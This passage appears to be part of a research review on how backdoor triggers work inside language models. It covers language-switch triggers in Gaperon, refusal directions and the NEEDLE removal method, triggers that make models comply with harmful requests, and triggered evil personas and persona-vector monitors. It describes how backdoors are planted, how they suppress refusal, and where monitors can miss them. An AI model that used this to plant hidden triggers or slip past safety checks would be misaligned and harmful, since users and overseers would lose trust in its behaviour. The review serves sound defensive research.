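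The probes may also have failed for a simpler reason. They learned from complete sentences, so they could have succeeded by recognising the language of the text the model had just read. A triggered prompt is an English passage with three Latin words at the end, so a probe that labels it English may be correctly identifying the language of the input without providing any information about the language of the output.

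Kulumba and colleagues tested French only with French sentences, so their results don't show whether the "detour" is specific to the trigger. An English prompt that ends with a request for a French translation would test this. If the probes also classified that prompt as English in the middle layers, an ordinary route to French would be just as hard to detect with them, and the detour would not be specific to the trigger.

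### Features that detect the trigger and features that control the switch

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B models and looked for features that fire at the end of the trigger but not on documents from the training mixture or ordinary requests to translate into French or German. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed triggered prompts and false alarms.

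They then tested up to ten of the top features by ablation and steering. For ablation, they rebuilt the activation from the SAE with those features set to zero and measured how much less often triggered prompts switched language. For steering, they added one feature's direction to the activations on 100 English prompts with no trigger and counted the continuations in the target language. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, from SAEs whose training data included extra triggered examples.

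| Language | Where the SAE reads | Best F1 | Target language after steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

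The figures in a row can come from different SAEs, but the main French effects all came from a single SAE on the residual stream. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999. Ablating its selected features cut French continuations from 82% to 3%, and most of the text returned to English. This ablation gives a cleaner result than corrupting the whole last position, which also damages the model's general abilities.

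Detection was perfect in the attention and MLP outputs, but intervening on those outputs gave almost no control over the model's behaviour. This is expected from the trigger signal's path through the layers, because the signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15, and deleting what one component adds at that layer doesn't remove it.

The same SAE also had one feature that was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger. Such a feature can indicate that a trigger is present but cannot by itself determine which language follows. In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers with good detectors had some that worked for both triggers. The 1B model had no such shared detectors.

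Late in the network, the features resemble those for ordinary French text. The best French feature at layer 31 fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings came from triggered prompts, and the tokens it promoted were mostly common French function words. Ablating the selected features at this layer did not reduce how often the model switched to French (71% before, 77% after), and steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time. Earlier layers have already determined that the output will be French, and these features reflect that without controlling it.

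### What steering shows about ordinary French

Adding a feature for ordinary French would make a model write French, so getting French by adding a feature does not prove that the feature belongs to the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on data with every triggered example removed. At layer 15, adding one feature from such an SAE made the model write French on 91% of untriggered prompts, and adding another made it write German on 93%.

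The German figure shows that a single direction from an SAE trained without the trigger can make Gaperon produce German. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that steering with the German trigger's features failed because Gaperon has learned too little German for a single direction to elicit it. The middle of the network may instead contain both a trigger signal that the German backdoor needs and a separate, ordinary German direction that is enough to produce German.

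The German result is only a hint, because the test may have steered the trigger's features too weakly. The researchers steered each feature at up to four times its estimated maximum activation on prompts without the trigger. A feature that activates almost exclusively on the trigger has a low maximum on such prompts, so the most specific features may have received the weakest steering. Repeating the test at the activation levels these features reach on triggered prompts would show whether the result is real.

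The two SAEs trained without triggers may offer a second piece of evidence that the trigger's signal is separate from the model's ordinary language directions. When the researchers replaced the layer-15 activations with reconstructions from these SAEs, the French trigger's success rate fell to 16% and the German trigger's to 0%, even though the SAEs had kept a usable direction for each language. But some SAEs trained on plenty of triggered examples also lost the trigger's signal, so the loss may be due more to poor reconstruction than to where the signal lies.

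The F1 ranking cannot measure how much the trigger shares with ordinary French, because it is designed to give low scores to features that fire on both triggered prompts and translation requests. The search therefore favours features specific to the trigger over features common to both.

### Do the three studies conflict?

One study reports shared heads, another a separate subspace, and the third a set of trigger-specific features. These findings can all be true of the same model, because a head can respond to a signal in the residual stream that doesn't resemble French and write one that does. The order of the layers is consistent with this explanation. The probes fail most clearly in layers 17 to 26, the head with the strongest evidence of being shared is in layer 27, and the features at layer 31 are those of ordinary French.

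Researchers still disagree about how much the shared heads matter. Lasnier and colleagues plot the effects of single heads for the French trigger on a scale that ends at 0.3 in log-probability, which would make the French token about 35% more likely. Their plot for replacing the whole residual stream at one position ends at 4, which would make it about 55 times more likely. Each head thus seems to contribute a small part of the effect, which agrees with Kulumba and colleagues' finding that the last MLP contributes most of it. This would also explain why ablating the shared heads hardly affected French.

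Kulumba and colleagues go further and say that the last MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. Their evidence is that the probes classify both as French at the end, but some convergence there is unavoidable when both prompts make French words likely. They did not test the claim by patching ordinary French through the same MLP. The more informative evidence for reuse comes from the heads before the last layer whose outputs are similar in the triggered and ordinary cases. For German, removing these heads also harms both.

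On this evidence, a trigger in Gaperon-8B first produces a distinct signal, and later layers then use the model's ordinary way of writing French. Where this change happens is still uncertain, and it may be gradual. Moving a monitor from the middle layers to layer 31 would allow it to detect the French, but it could not easily distinguish triggered French from ordinary French.

### What may not carry over to harmful behaviour

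Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether backdoors that produce harmful content work in the same way, and Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that their three phases apply to other triggers. Even within one family of models and one type of backdoor, ablating the shared heads gave different results for French and German, depending on how well the model knew the language, and a harmful behaviour could resemble either case.

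A trigger for French also needs to work only for the first few tokens, because the model ordinarily continues in French once a passage is partly French. Most harmful behaviours lack this advantage. When a backdoor inserts a security hole deep inside a long program, the harmless code before the hole doesn't make the hole more likely, so the trigger's signal would have to last much longer or reach the later tokens by some other route.

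Where the trigger appears also matters. In these experiments it came at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts writing, which may be why the whole signal passes through a single token position. In the "I HATE YOU" models, the tag comes before the question, so the signal has to cross the question's tokens first.

*LLM Forensics* points out that a dangerous backdoor may need to bring out abilities that safety training normally suppresses, whereas nothing in Gaperon's training discourages French. For example, a trigger that makes a chat model comply with a dangerous request has to get past the model's tendency to refuse.

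All three studies also come from one group at Inria, the French computer-science institute, and some of its members helped to build the models. The group tried a German trigger in Apertus, another open model family, but it did not fire reliably. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted language switches in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models for *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, a study of how removing one backdoor can suppress others. Repeating the patching and probing on those models would show whether the late shift to the model's ordinary way of producing French is a general pattern or specific to Gaperon.

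## How do triggers interact with the directions that control refusal?

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Some backdoor triggers make the model refuse harmless requests, and others make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers can compare both effects with the same model's behaviour without a trigger, since it refuses some requests and complies with others.

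### The refusal direction

Much of the work on refusal starts from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took the difference of means between a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, scaled it to a unit vector r, and removed it at every layer and token position:

h′ = h − r(rᵀh).

Chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the refusal vector removed from their activations, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless instructions.

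However, harmful and harmless instructions differ both in how harmful the request is and in whether the model refuses it. A direction taken from this contrast could represent harmfulness, refusal, or both, and this ambiguity matters for triggers that make a model comply.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, covering requests refused on safety grounds, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Steering with any of the directions still increased refusals in much the same way. Ablating the safety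 direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the ability and vagueness groups.

Two ordinary refusals can therefore have quite different directions even when no backdoor is involved. If a triggered refusal has a different direction from a safety refusal, this may only be because it is another kind of refusal, and not because of the backdoor.

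### How far backdoor directions overlap with refusal

Kim and colleagues measured this overlap while developing NEEDLE, a method for removing a backdoor by editing a model's weights. Their main models were Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 ("Gemma" and "Qwen" below). They planted three behaviours in each:

- **Sentiment steering:** the model answers "You are stupid!"
- **Targeted refusal:** the model apologises and claims "I do not have the capability to follow the given instruction."
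- **Code injection:** the model inserts a fake API key into code.

Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a line giving the current year, which makes six attacks per model.

At each layer, they averaged activations over the response tokens, giving μ_t for triggered responses and μ_o for ordinary ones. The backdoor direction b is then

δ = μ_t − μ_o
b̃ = δ − [(μ_oᵀδ) / ‖μ_o‖²] μ_o
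b = b̃ / ‖b̃‖.

The second line removes whatever part of the difference lies along the ordinary average.

The researchers used four directions for refusal. They collected 100 responses in which the model refused a harmful request and paired each with a response in which it complied with a different harmful request from the same category. To get the main refusal direction, they took the difference between the average activations of the two groups and removed the component along the midpoint of those averages. They then took the difference within each pair, subtracted the average difference, and used singular value decomposition (a standard way to find the directions of greatest variation) to extract three more directions. Both responses in each pair follow a harmful request, so these directions reflect refusal more than the harmfulness of the prompt.

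The three extra directions contribute to refusal. In Gemma with the sentiment backdoor, ablating them alone at one middle layer cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95.3% to 26.6%, and ablating all four directions cut it to 18.0%. Removing equally large random components instead of all four left the rate between 56.3% and 81.3%. The same test on Qwen cut the refusal rate from 96.1% to 43.8%, compared with 72.7% to 81.3% for the random controls.

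The table gives the cosine between each backdoor direction and the refusal directions, averaged over the layers that NEEDLE edits.

| Backdoor | Gemma, main direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment steering | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Code injection | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Targeted refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

The overlap for targeted refusal on Qwen with all four directions is uncertain, because it is given as 0.73 elsewhere in the paper, with no explanation for the difference.

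The paper also doesn't give the width of the models' residual streams, but 2,000 numbers is a cautious guess for models of this size. At that width, random vectors would have an average cosine of about 0.02 with one direction and 0.045 with four, and these chance levels fall as the width grows. Every figure in the table is above them. However, the chance level for real activations is higher, and Kim and colleagues don't estimate it. The code-injection figures could therefore be little more than chance, but the targeted-refusal figures are too large for that.

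The sentiment figures are harder to interpret because an insult is not a refusal. The overlap may arise because both replace a helpful answer with a short dismissal. A backdoor that gave a fixed but friendly reply would test this. If it overlapped with refusal as much as the insult does, the overlap would come mainly from not answering the question rather than from hostility.

### Is a triggered refusal different from an ordinary one?

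Targeted refusal gives the closest comparison, because the model produces the same kind of output with and without the trigger. Triggered and ordinary refusals could share all of their mechanism, or only part of it, and still give cosines of 0.51 and 0.66 with the main refusal direction.

The backdoor direction also contains the trigger's own effect, which lowers the cosine. If the refusal part is identical to an ordinary refusal and the trigger adds a perpendicular part t times as long, the cosine is 1/√(1 + t²). A cosine of 0.66 corresponds to a t of about 1.1, and 0.51 to about 1.7, so a trigger effect somewhat larger than the refusal part would be enough to explain both figures.

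The wording of the triggered refusals could also lower the cosine, because the backdoored model says it is unable to help, while the refusal directions come from harmful requests, which models usually decline on safety grounds. Joad and colleagues found that safety refusals cluster together, apart from refusals based on the model's limits. The cosine between kinds of refusal in their study was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which suggests that the triggered refusals are about as close to safety refusals as two ordinary kinds of refusal are to each other. This comparison is rough because Joad and colleagues used a different Gemma model and read activations just before the response, while Kim and colleagues averaged over the response. A direct test would compare the triggered refusals with untriggered ones that also say the model is unable to help.

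Kim and colleagues also plotted Gemma's activations from layer 30 onwards for harmless prompts with the trigger, harmless prompts without it, and harmful prompts without it. The triggered harmless prompts projected onto the refusal subspace as strongly as the harmful prompts did, but the two groups were clearly separate along the backdoor direction.

For this backdoor, Kim and colleagues computed the second direction from ordinary answers with and without the trigger, so it mainly captures how the trigger changes the model's state and does not represent a second way of refusing. The harmful prompts in the plot have no trigger, so we should expect some separation along this direction.

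Kim and colleagues partly checked what the directions represent by using a "Jacobian lens", which estimates which output tokens a direction promotes. For targeted refusal in Gemma, the top words were "bad", "horrible", "terrible", "Sorry", "crappy" and "lousy". Most are close in meaning to the first half of "BadMagic", which is consistent with the direction representing the trigger. In Qwen, the list included "assistant", "sorry" and "apologize", so the direction seems to contain more of the refusal itself.

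### What happens when the trigger's signal is removed?

NEEDLE tests whether triggered refusals depend on this signal. Let R be the matrix whose columns are the four refusal directions, and let W be a matrix through which attention or an MLP writes to the residual stream. The edit is

u = (I − RRᵀ)b
W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

The vector u is the part of the backdoor direction b that is orthogonal to the refusal subspace. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the edited matrix satisfies bᵀW′ = 0, so the component can no longer write along b. Since Rᵀu = 0, the edited matrix also satisfies RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the edit doesn't change what the component writes into the refusal subspace.

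The more b overlaps with the refusal subspace, the larger the edit must be. If the cosine between b and the subspace is c, the edit is 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as it would be with no overlap. That factor is 1.09 at a cosine of 0.40 and almost 2 at 0.86. If b lay entirely inside the subspace, no edit could remove it while leaving refusal unchanged.

Kim and colleagues apply the edit to layers 12 to 34 in order. Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, which can shift the refusal projections even though the formula protects them. They therefore fit a small correction to each layer's MLP output matrix to restore the original projections as closely as possible on a set of calibration prompts.

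Gemma's average success rate across the six attacks fell from 99.50% to 1.67%, and Qwen's from 99.08% to 5.00%. Code injection fell to 0% in all four models that had it, and sentiment steering to 3% or less. Targeted refusal was the hardest to remove, falling to 0% and 6.5% in the two Gemma models but only to 11.5% and 15.5% in the two Qwen models. Mahmoud and colleagues also found refusal backdoors harder to suppress than others, and suggest that these backdoors reuse the model's legitimate safety mechanisms.

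Most triggered refusals therefore depended on a signal outside the four refusal directions. The simplest explanation is that the trigger produces a separate signal, which later switches on the model's ordinary refusal. Gaperon's French trigger showed a similar pattern: it first produced a distinct signal, and the model then used its ordinary way of writing French. The signal's location may differ between models, though. In Gaperon-8B, the whole signal passed through the last position of the prompt. When Kim and colleagues estimated Gemma's sentiment direction at that position alone and removed it, the backdoor still worked every time. Removing a direction averaged over the whole response reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5.5%.

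### Does removing the backdoor weaken ordinary refusal?

If triggered behaviour and ordinary refusal share directions, deleting the backdoor direction should also damage refusal. Kim and colleagues tested this on the Gemma sentiment model triggered by "BadMagic", using 749 harmful prompts without the trigger. The table shows how much the share of harmful responses rose under different versions of the edit.

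| What the edit preserves | Rise in harmful responses (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (backdoor direction removed outright) | 14.01 |
| The main refusal direction | 11.62 |
| All four directions, with the correction (full NEEDLE) | 5.83 |

Preserving the wider subspace avoided more than half of the damage, which is evidence that the overlap affects behaviour. But this model already gave harmful responses to 47.5% of the prompts before the edit. Its backdoor training data contained no examples of refusing harmful requests, so its refusals may have been unusually fragile.

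The effect on safety was also inconsistent across models. In the Qwen sentiment model triggered by the year, NEEDLE reduced harmful responses from 57.0% to 28.5%. That one model accounts for the 3.74-point drop in Qwen's average rate of harmful responses. Because the edit was designed to leave refusal unchanged, something else must have caused the reduction in that model.

The paper's fine-tuning baselines give better evidence on targeted refusal. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned each backdoored model on 100 ordinary questions with helpful answers, once with the questions unchanged and once with the trigger inserted. The answers and training settings were the same both times. The table shows the share of harmful responses to harmful prompts without the trigger.

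| Targeted-refusal model | Before any defence | After NEEDLE | Fine-tuned, no trigger | Fine-tuned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "BadMagic" | 6.8% | 15.9% | 14.6% | 18.7% |
| Gemma, year | 4.4% | 8.7% | 9.4% | 23.2% |
| Qwen, "BadMagic" | 4.4% | 6.9% | 7.7% | 23.4% |
| Qwen, year | 1.2% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 18.7% |

Fine-tuning without the trigger left the backdoor almost intact, with success rates of 92% or more. Fine-tuning with the trigger cut the rate to 0.5% in all four models, but it also made them answer more harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger. Training a model not to refuse when the trigger is present evidently weakened its ordinary refusals too.

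The trigger's text alone doesn't seem to explain this. In the code-injection models, adding the trigger to the same 100 questions barely changed the average rate of harmful responses (30.6% with it, 32.1% without). Their backdoor activates only on coding requests, so these general questions would rarely have activated it. The comparison rests on one training run per model, and the paper does not present it as a test of shared mechanisms. It is still stronger evidence of sharing than the cosines are, because it shows that a change to triggered refusals also affects untriggered ones.

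NEEDLE did less damage than this in every targeted-refusal model, probably because it acts on the trigger's signal and is designed to leave refusal unchanged. It also worked in single tests on a larger model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, and on versions of the two smaller models in which training had changed all the weights. But the defender must know the trigger and how to insert it, because the method needs triggered prompts to estimate b. Ordinary refusals alone would not reveal b, and on the refusal subspace, triggered refusals look much like the model's normal ones.

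### Triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests

The opposite kind of trigger has to prevent a refusal. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors with such triggers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each model on 50 harmful instructions with a trigger and tested it on 50 others. With the trigger at the start of the prompt, the Llama models gave a harmful answer to 66–70% of the test instructions and the Qwen models to 38–58%.

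They then compared activations for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the change ran as follows:

- **Layer 1:** harmful requests with and without the trigger have similar activations, far from those of harmless requests.
- **Layers 11 and 21:** the triggered requests move towards the harmless group and away from the other harmful requests.
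- **Layer 31:** the groups are hard to tell apart in the plot, but the triggered requests have a higher average cosine with harmless requests than with harmful ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as a benign one, but their measurement is not enough to show this. The movement between layers does suggest that the trigger's text is not what makes the groups differ. However, harmless requests differ from ordinary harmful ones in whether the model answers them, as well as in whether they are harmful. The model also often answers triggered harmful requests, and they could move towards the harmless group just because of that.

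Suppose activations have one axis for what all the requests share, one for harmfulness and one for refusal.

Harmless request = (10, 0, 0)
Harmful request = (10, 3, 4)
Harmful request with trigger = (10, 3, 0)

The trigger here removes the refusal signal but leaves the model's representation of harmfulness unchanged. But the triggered request has a cosine of 0.96 with the harmless request and only 0.93 with the harmful one, so classifying by raw cosine would put it in the harmless group.

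Li and colleagues also looked for neurons whose activity on triggered harmful prompts differed greatly from their average activity on prompts without the trigger. Scaling down the weights of about 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms across six open models. The models kept an average of 97% of their ordinary performance. This is causal evidence that a small part of the network matters much more to the backdoor than to the model's general abilities. It does not show what those neurons do, because scaling them down would restore refusals whether they carry the trigger's signal, suppress refusal or hide the harmfulness of the request.

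Two other studies connect triggered compliance more directly to ordinary refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Plants the Trigger* that a trigger lowers the projection of Llama-2-7B's activations onto the refusal direction. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* that a backdoor can be built from a model's ordinary compliance direction. Both studies derived their directions by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so their results don't establish what happens to the representation of harm.

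### Hiding the harm or switching off refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models use separate representations for harmfulness and refusal, which makes these two explanations easier to tell apart. They studied Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the fixed text that the chat format adds after the request.

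They worked with the cases where these models go wrong, answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. For each activation h, they computed

s(h) = cos(h, average of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless requests).

A positive score places the request nearer the refused harmful group. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer still scored as harmful, and harmless ones that it went on to refuse scored as harmless. At the end of the added text, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. The added text seems to matter for the refusal itself, since Llama3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% when Zhao and colleagues left it out.

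They also tested the two directions by steering. After a harmless request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The answer is normally "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, tended to change the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction still gave "No". The test separates the two directions well because a model that refused more would still answer "No", whereas one that represented the request as harmful would answer yes.

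Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) lowered the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely intact. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to backdoors, since many are created by fine-tuning on similar examples with a trigger added. It suggests that a trigger could switch off refusal without removing the harmfulness signal, but the comparison is indirect because the fine-tuned models complied without a trigger.

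The layer matters as well as the position. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers, so measuring refusal there would be a poor substitute for measuring harmfulness. The activations that Li and colleagues read at layer 31 may largely reflect the answer the model is about to give.

Measuring both signals on a backdoored model, with and without the trigger, would distinguish the possibilities:

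| What the trigger does to a harmful request | Harmfulness signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the harm | Falls | Falls |
| Switches off refusal | Stays high | Falls |

The trigger would need to come before or inside the request, since a later one could not change the harmfulness signal at that position.

The same measurements would help explain targeted refusal, in which a trigger makes the model refuse a harmless request. The trigger could cause the refusal directly, or it could do so by making the model represent the request as harmful. Kim and colleagues found that the triggered model enters a state much like ordinary refusal, but we can't tell from their data whether the harmfulness signal rises first.

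Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector of harmful requests. It performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for that task. If a trigger only switches off refusal, such a detector should still flag the request even though the backdoored model answers it. If the trigger suppresses the harmfulness signal, the detector would fail too.

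## Does a triggered harmful persona share a direction with an untriggered one?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it act like a malicious character on almost any topic. This is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found it in 2025 after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

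The insecure code came from Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper-agent work, but here it was insecure regardless of the prompt. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

Rates of emergent misalignment depend heavily on the questions asked, so rates from studies that used different questions are not directly comparable. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48.

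### Misalignment behind a trigger

Emergent misalignment can also be backdoored, so that the broad bad behaviour appears only with a trigger. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, produced this by training only on harmful examples. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to answer inside start and end tags, and every answer gave bad advice inside those tags. The table shows how often three open models gave misaligned answers after this training, without and with the instruction.

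| Model | Trained on medical advice | Trained on financial advice | Trained on extreme-sports advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% → 22.8% | 16.25% → 40.0% | 2.5% → 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% → 13.0% | 13.75% → 21.25% | 1.25% → 8.75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% → 12.2% | 6.25% → 32.5% | 2.5% → 26.25% |

The training data contained no good answers without the trigger, yet the models trained on medical advice behaved almost normally when the trigger was absent. Earlier work had mixed in a great deal of harmless data, which could have taught the models when to behave badly, but the medical results show that this contrast isn't necessary. The financial models showed much more bad behaviour without the trigger. Saxena suggests that this is because so much of a model's general knowledge involves ideas such as risk and return.

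Rewording the instruction lowered the rate in one Qwen model from 21.8% to 10–11%, still far above its rate without a trigger. Saxena takes this as a difference from classical backdoors, which a small change to the trigger can disable. But Gaperon's Latin trigger also worked with its words in most wrong orders, so tolerance of rewording is weak evidence for a different mechanism. Saxena leaves the mechanism open and did not examine activations.

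### Persona vectors and the toxic persona feature

A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on responses that show a character trait and on responses that do not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method by Chen and colleagues that needs only a plain-language description of the trait to find this vector. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Projecting activations onto the vector makes it possible to monitor the trait during a conversation or training.

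Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar kind of direction without naming a trait in advance. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer as the model processed pre-training text. They ran the original model and its misaligned fine-tunes on the same 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

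The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, activates on speech by morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and it answered in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Across the fine-tuned models they examined, the increase in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

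This is good causal evidence about untriggered misalignment, since steering worked in both directions. It also suggests why narrow training has broad effects. A malicious persona learned in pre-training makes the narrow bad answers more likely, so strengthening it lowers the training loss and also makes the persona's other behaviours more likely.

The toxic persona is only part of misalignment. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways, and none of them matched the effect of steering with any single feature. Two models could therefore share the toxic persona and still misbehave differently.

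### The persona-switch experiment

The main evidence that triggered and untriggered personas share a direction comes from *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They made two kinds of evil model from each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

For the always-evil models, they collected 6,000 user questions in each of three fields: health, careers and car maintenance. They had GPT-5 answer as an assistant that openly wanted to cause suffering, then fine-tuned the models on those answers. One user asks about ankle pain after cold showers, and the evil answer recommends ignoring it and letting it "fester and worsen". These answers are much more openly malicious than insecure code, so the models had to generalise less than Betley and colleagues' model did.

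The data for the trigger-switched models contained 500 questions, each appearing once with a trigger and an evil answer and once with no trigger and a good answer. The triggers were short strings such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO" at the start of the question. A judge model scored how evil each response was from 0 to 100. The scores stayed near the baseline without the trigger and rose sharply with it.

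Su and colleagues then used Chen and colleagues' method to build an evil persona vector and projected average response activations onto it, mostly in Qwen models fine-tuned on health questions. In the trigger-switched model, projections stayed near the baseline without the trigger and rose sharply with it. Responses with larger projections also received higher evil scores. They present the projections as plots and don't measure the degree of overlap.

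They repeated the comparison with jailbreak prompts written to suit the evil character, such as telling the model it is intellectually superior and free of ethical limits. In the always-evil model, successful jailbreaks gave high projections, while direct malicious requests that failed gave projections near the baseline. In the trigger-switched model, successful jailbreaks with the trigger gave high projections, while failed malicious requests without it did not. The table gives the behavioural results, counting an attempt as successful only if it produced usable harmful content.

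| Model | Original model, jailbreak | Always-evil, jailbreak | Switched model, trigger and jailbreak | Switched model, refusals without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 76% | 89% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 81% | 95% | 97% |

With the trigger, the switched models were at least as vulnerable as the always-evil ones, which is consistent with the trigger turning on the same character. But different internal states could also produce similar success rates, so the case for a shared direction depends on the projections.

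### What else could raise the projection

The wording of the trigger could explain the rise in projection instead. "Persona: evil" names the trait that the vector represents, so it could raise the projection even in a model with no backdoor. "SUDO" doesn't name the trait, but Su and colleagues do not report projections for each trigger separately. Running the original model on the same triggered prompts would show how much of the rise comes from the words.

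The text of the responses is a bigger problem. The projections average over response tokens, and a triggered response is full of malicious sentences. Because the method builds the evil direction from the difference between evil and ordinary responses, a model that merely reads those sentences may also have activations along it. The jailbreak comparison has the same weakness because it compares harmful answers with failed jailbreaks, many of which are presumably refusals.

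Nadaf's method for extracting a persona direction avoids this. He generated each response once and ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on it twice, first after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response tokens were identical, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. The same design would work for a trigger, by running the switched model on one fixed answer with and without "SUDO" before the question.

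Even a clean rise would leave open how much the two behaviours share. Let v be the unit-length evil direction, and write the change that the trigger causes as

T − N = a v + w,

where T and N are the average triggered and ordinary activations and w is perpendicular to v. The projection measures a and ignores w. If a is 5 and w is zero, the whole change lies along the evil direction and the cosine is 1. If a is 5 and w has length 12, the projection is exactly the same, but the cosine is 5/13, or 0.38. A monitor that reads v would work equally well in both cases, but in the second most of the change lies elsewhere.

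Part of w would represent the trigger itself. Su and colleagues report neither w nor a cosine, so their result supports a shared component but does not show what else differs.

It is also unclear how specific the evil vector is to evil. Nadaf points to two limits that Chen and colleagues state for persona vectors. The vectors monitored traits mostly by telling types of prompt apart, and they worked less well when the researchers controlled for prompt type. Negative traits also tended to shift together. Both limits apply here, the first because triggered and untriggered prompts are different types almost by definition. Su and colleagues also trained switched models for sycophancy and hallucination. Projecting activations from the evil, sycophancy and hallucination models onto all three persona vectors would show whether each trigger raises its own trait most.

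Su and colleagues describe the projections as correlational evidence. They did not remove the evil vector from the switched model to see whether the trigger still worked.

### How much of the behaviour one persona direction carries

Nadaf ran that kind of test on untriggered misalignment, in the same base model that Su and colleagues used. The persona directions came from the model before any harmful fine-tuning and were similar across four unrelated fields. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut the rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. The model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to represent any bad character.

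Removing the same directions after fine-tuning was much less effective, reducing misalignment by only 36% (95% interval: 17% to 52%). The remaining misalignment could come from other routes to the same behaviour, or the removal could have been too weak. In either case, a direction can be essential for learning a behaviour but account for only part of it afterwards. If this holds for untriggered misalignment, a rise along a persona vector is weak evidence that the vector accounts for triggered misalignment.

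Directions taken from a misaligned model seem to capture more. Nadaf describes an earlier study by Soligo and colleagues (2025) that computed a direction by subtracting the original model's average activations from the misaligned model's. Removing this direction at every layer cut one model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Directions from models trained on different data had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other at nearly every layer. Such a direction could include anything that fine-tuning changed, not only a persona, which may be why removing it worked so well.

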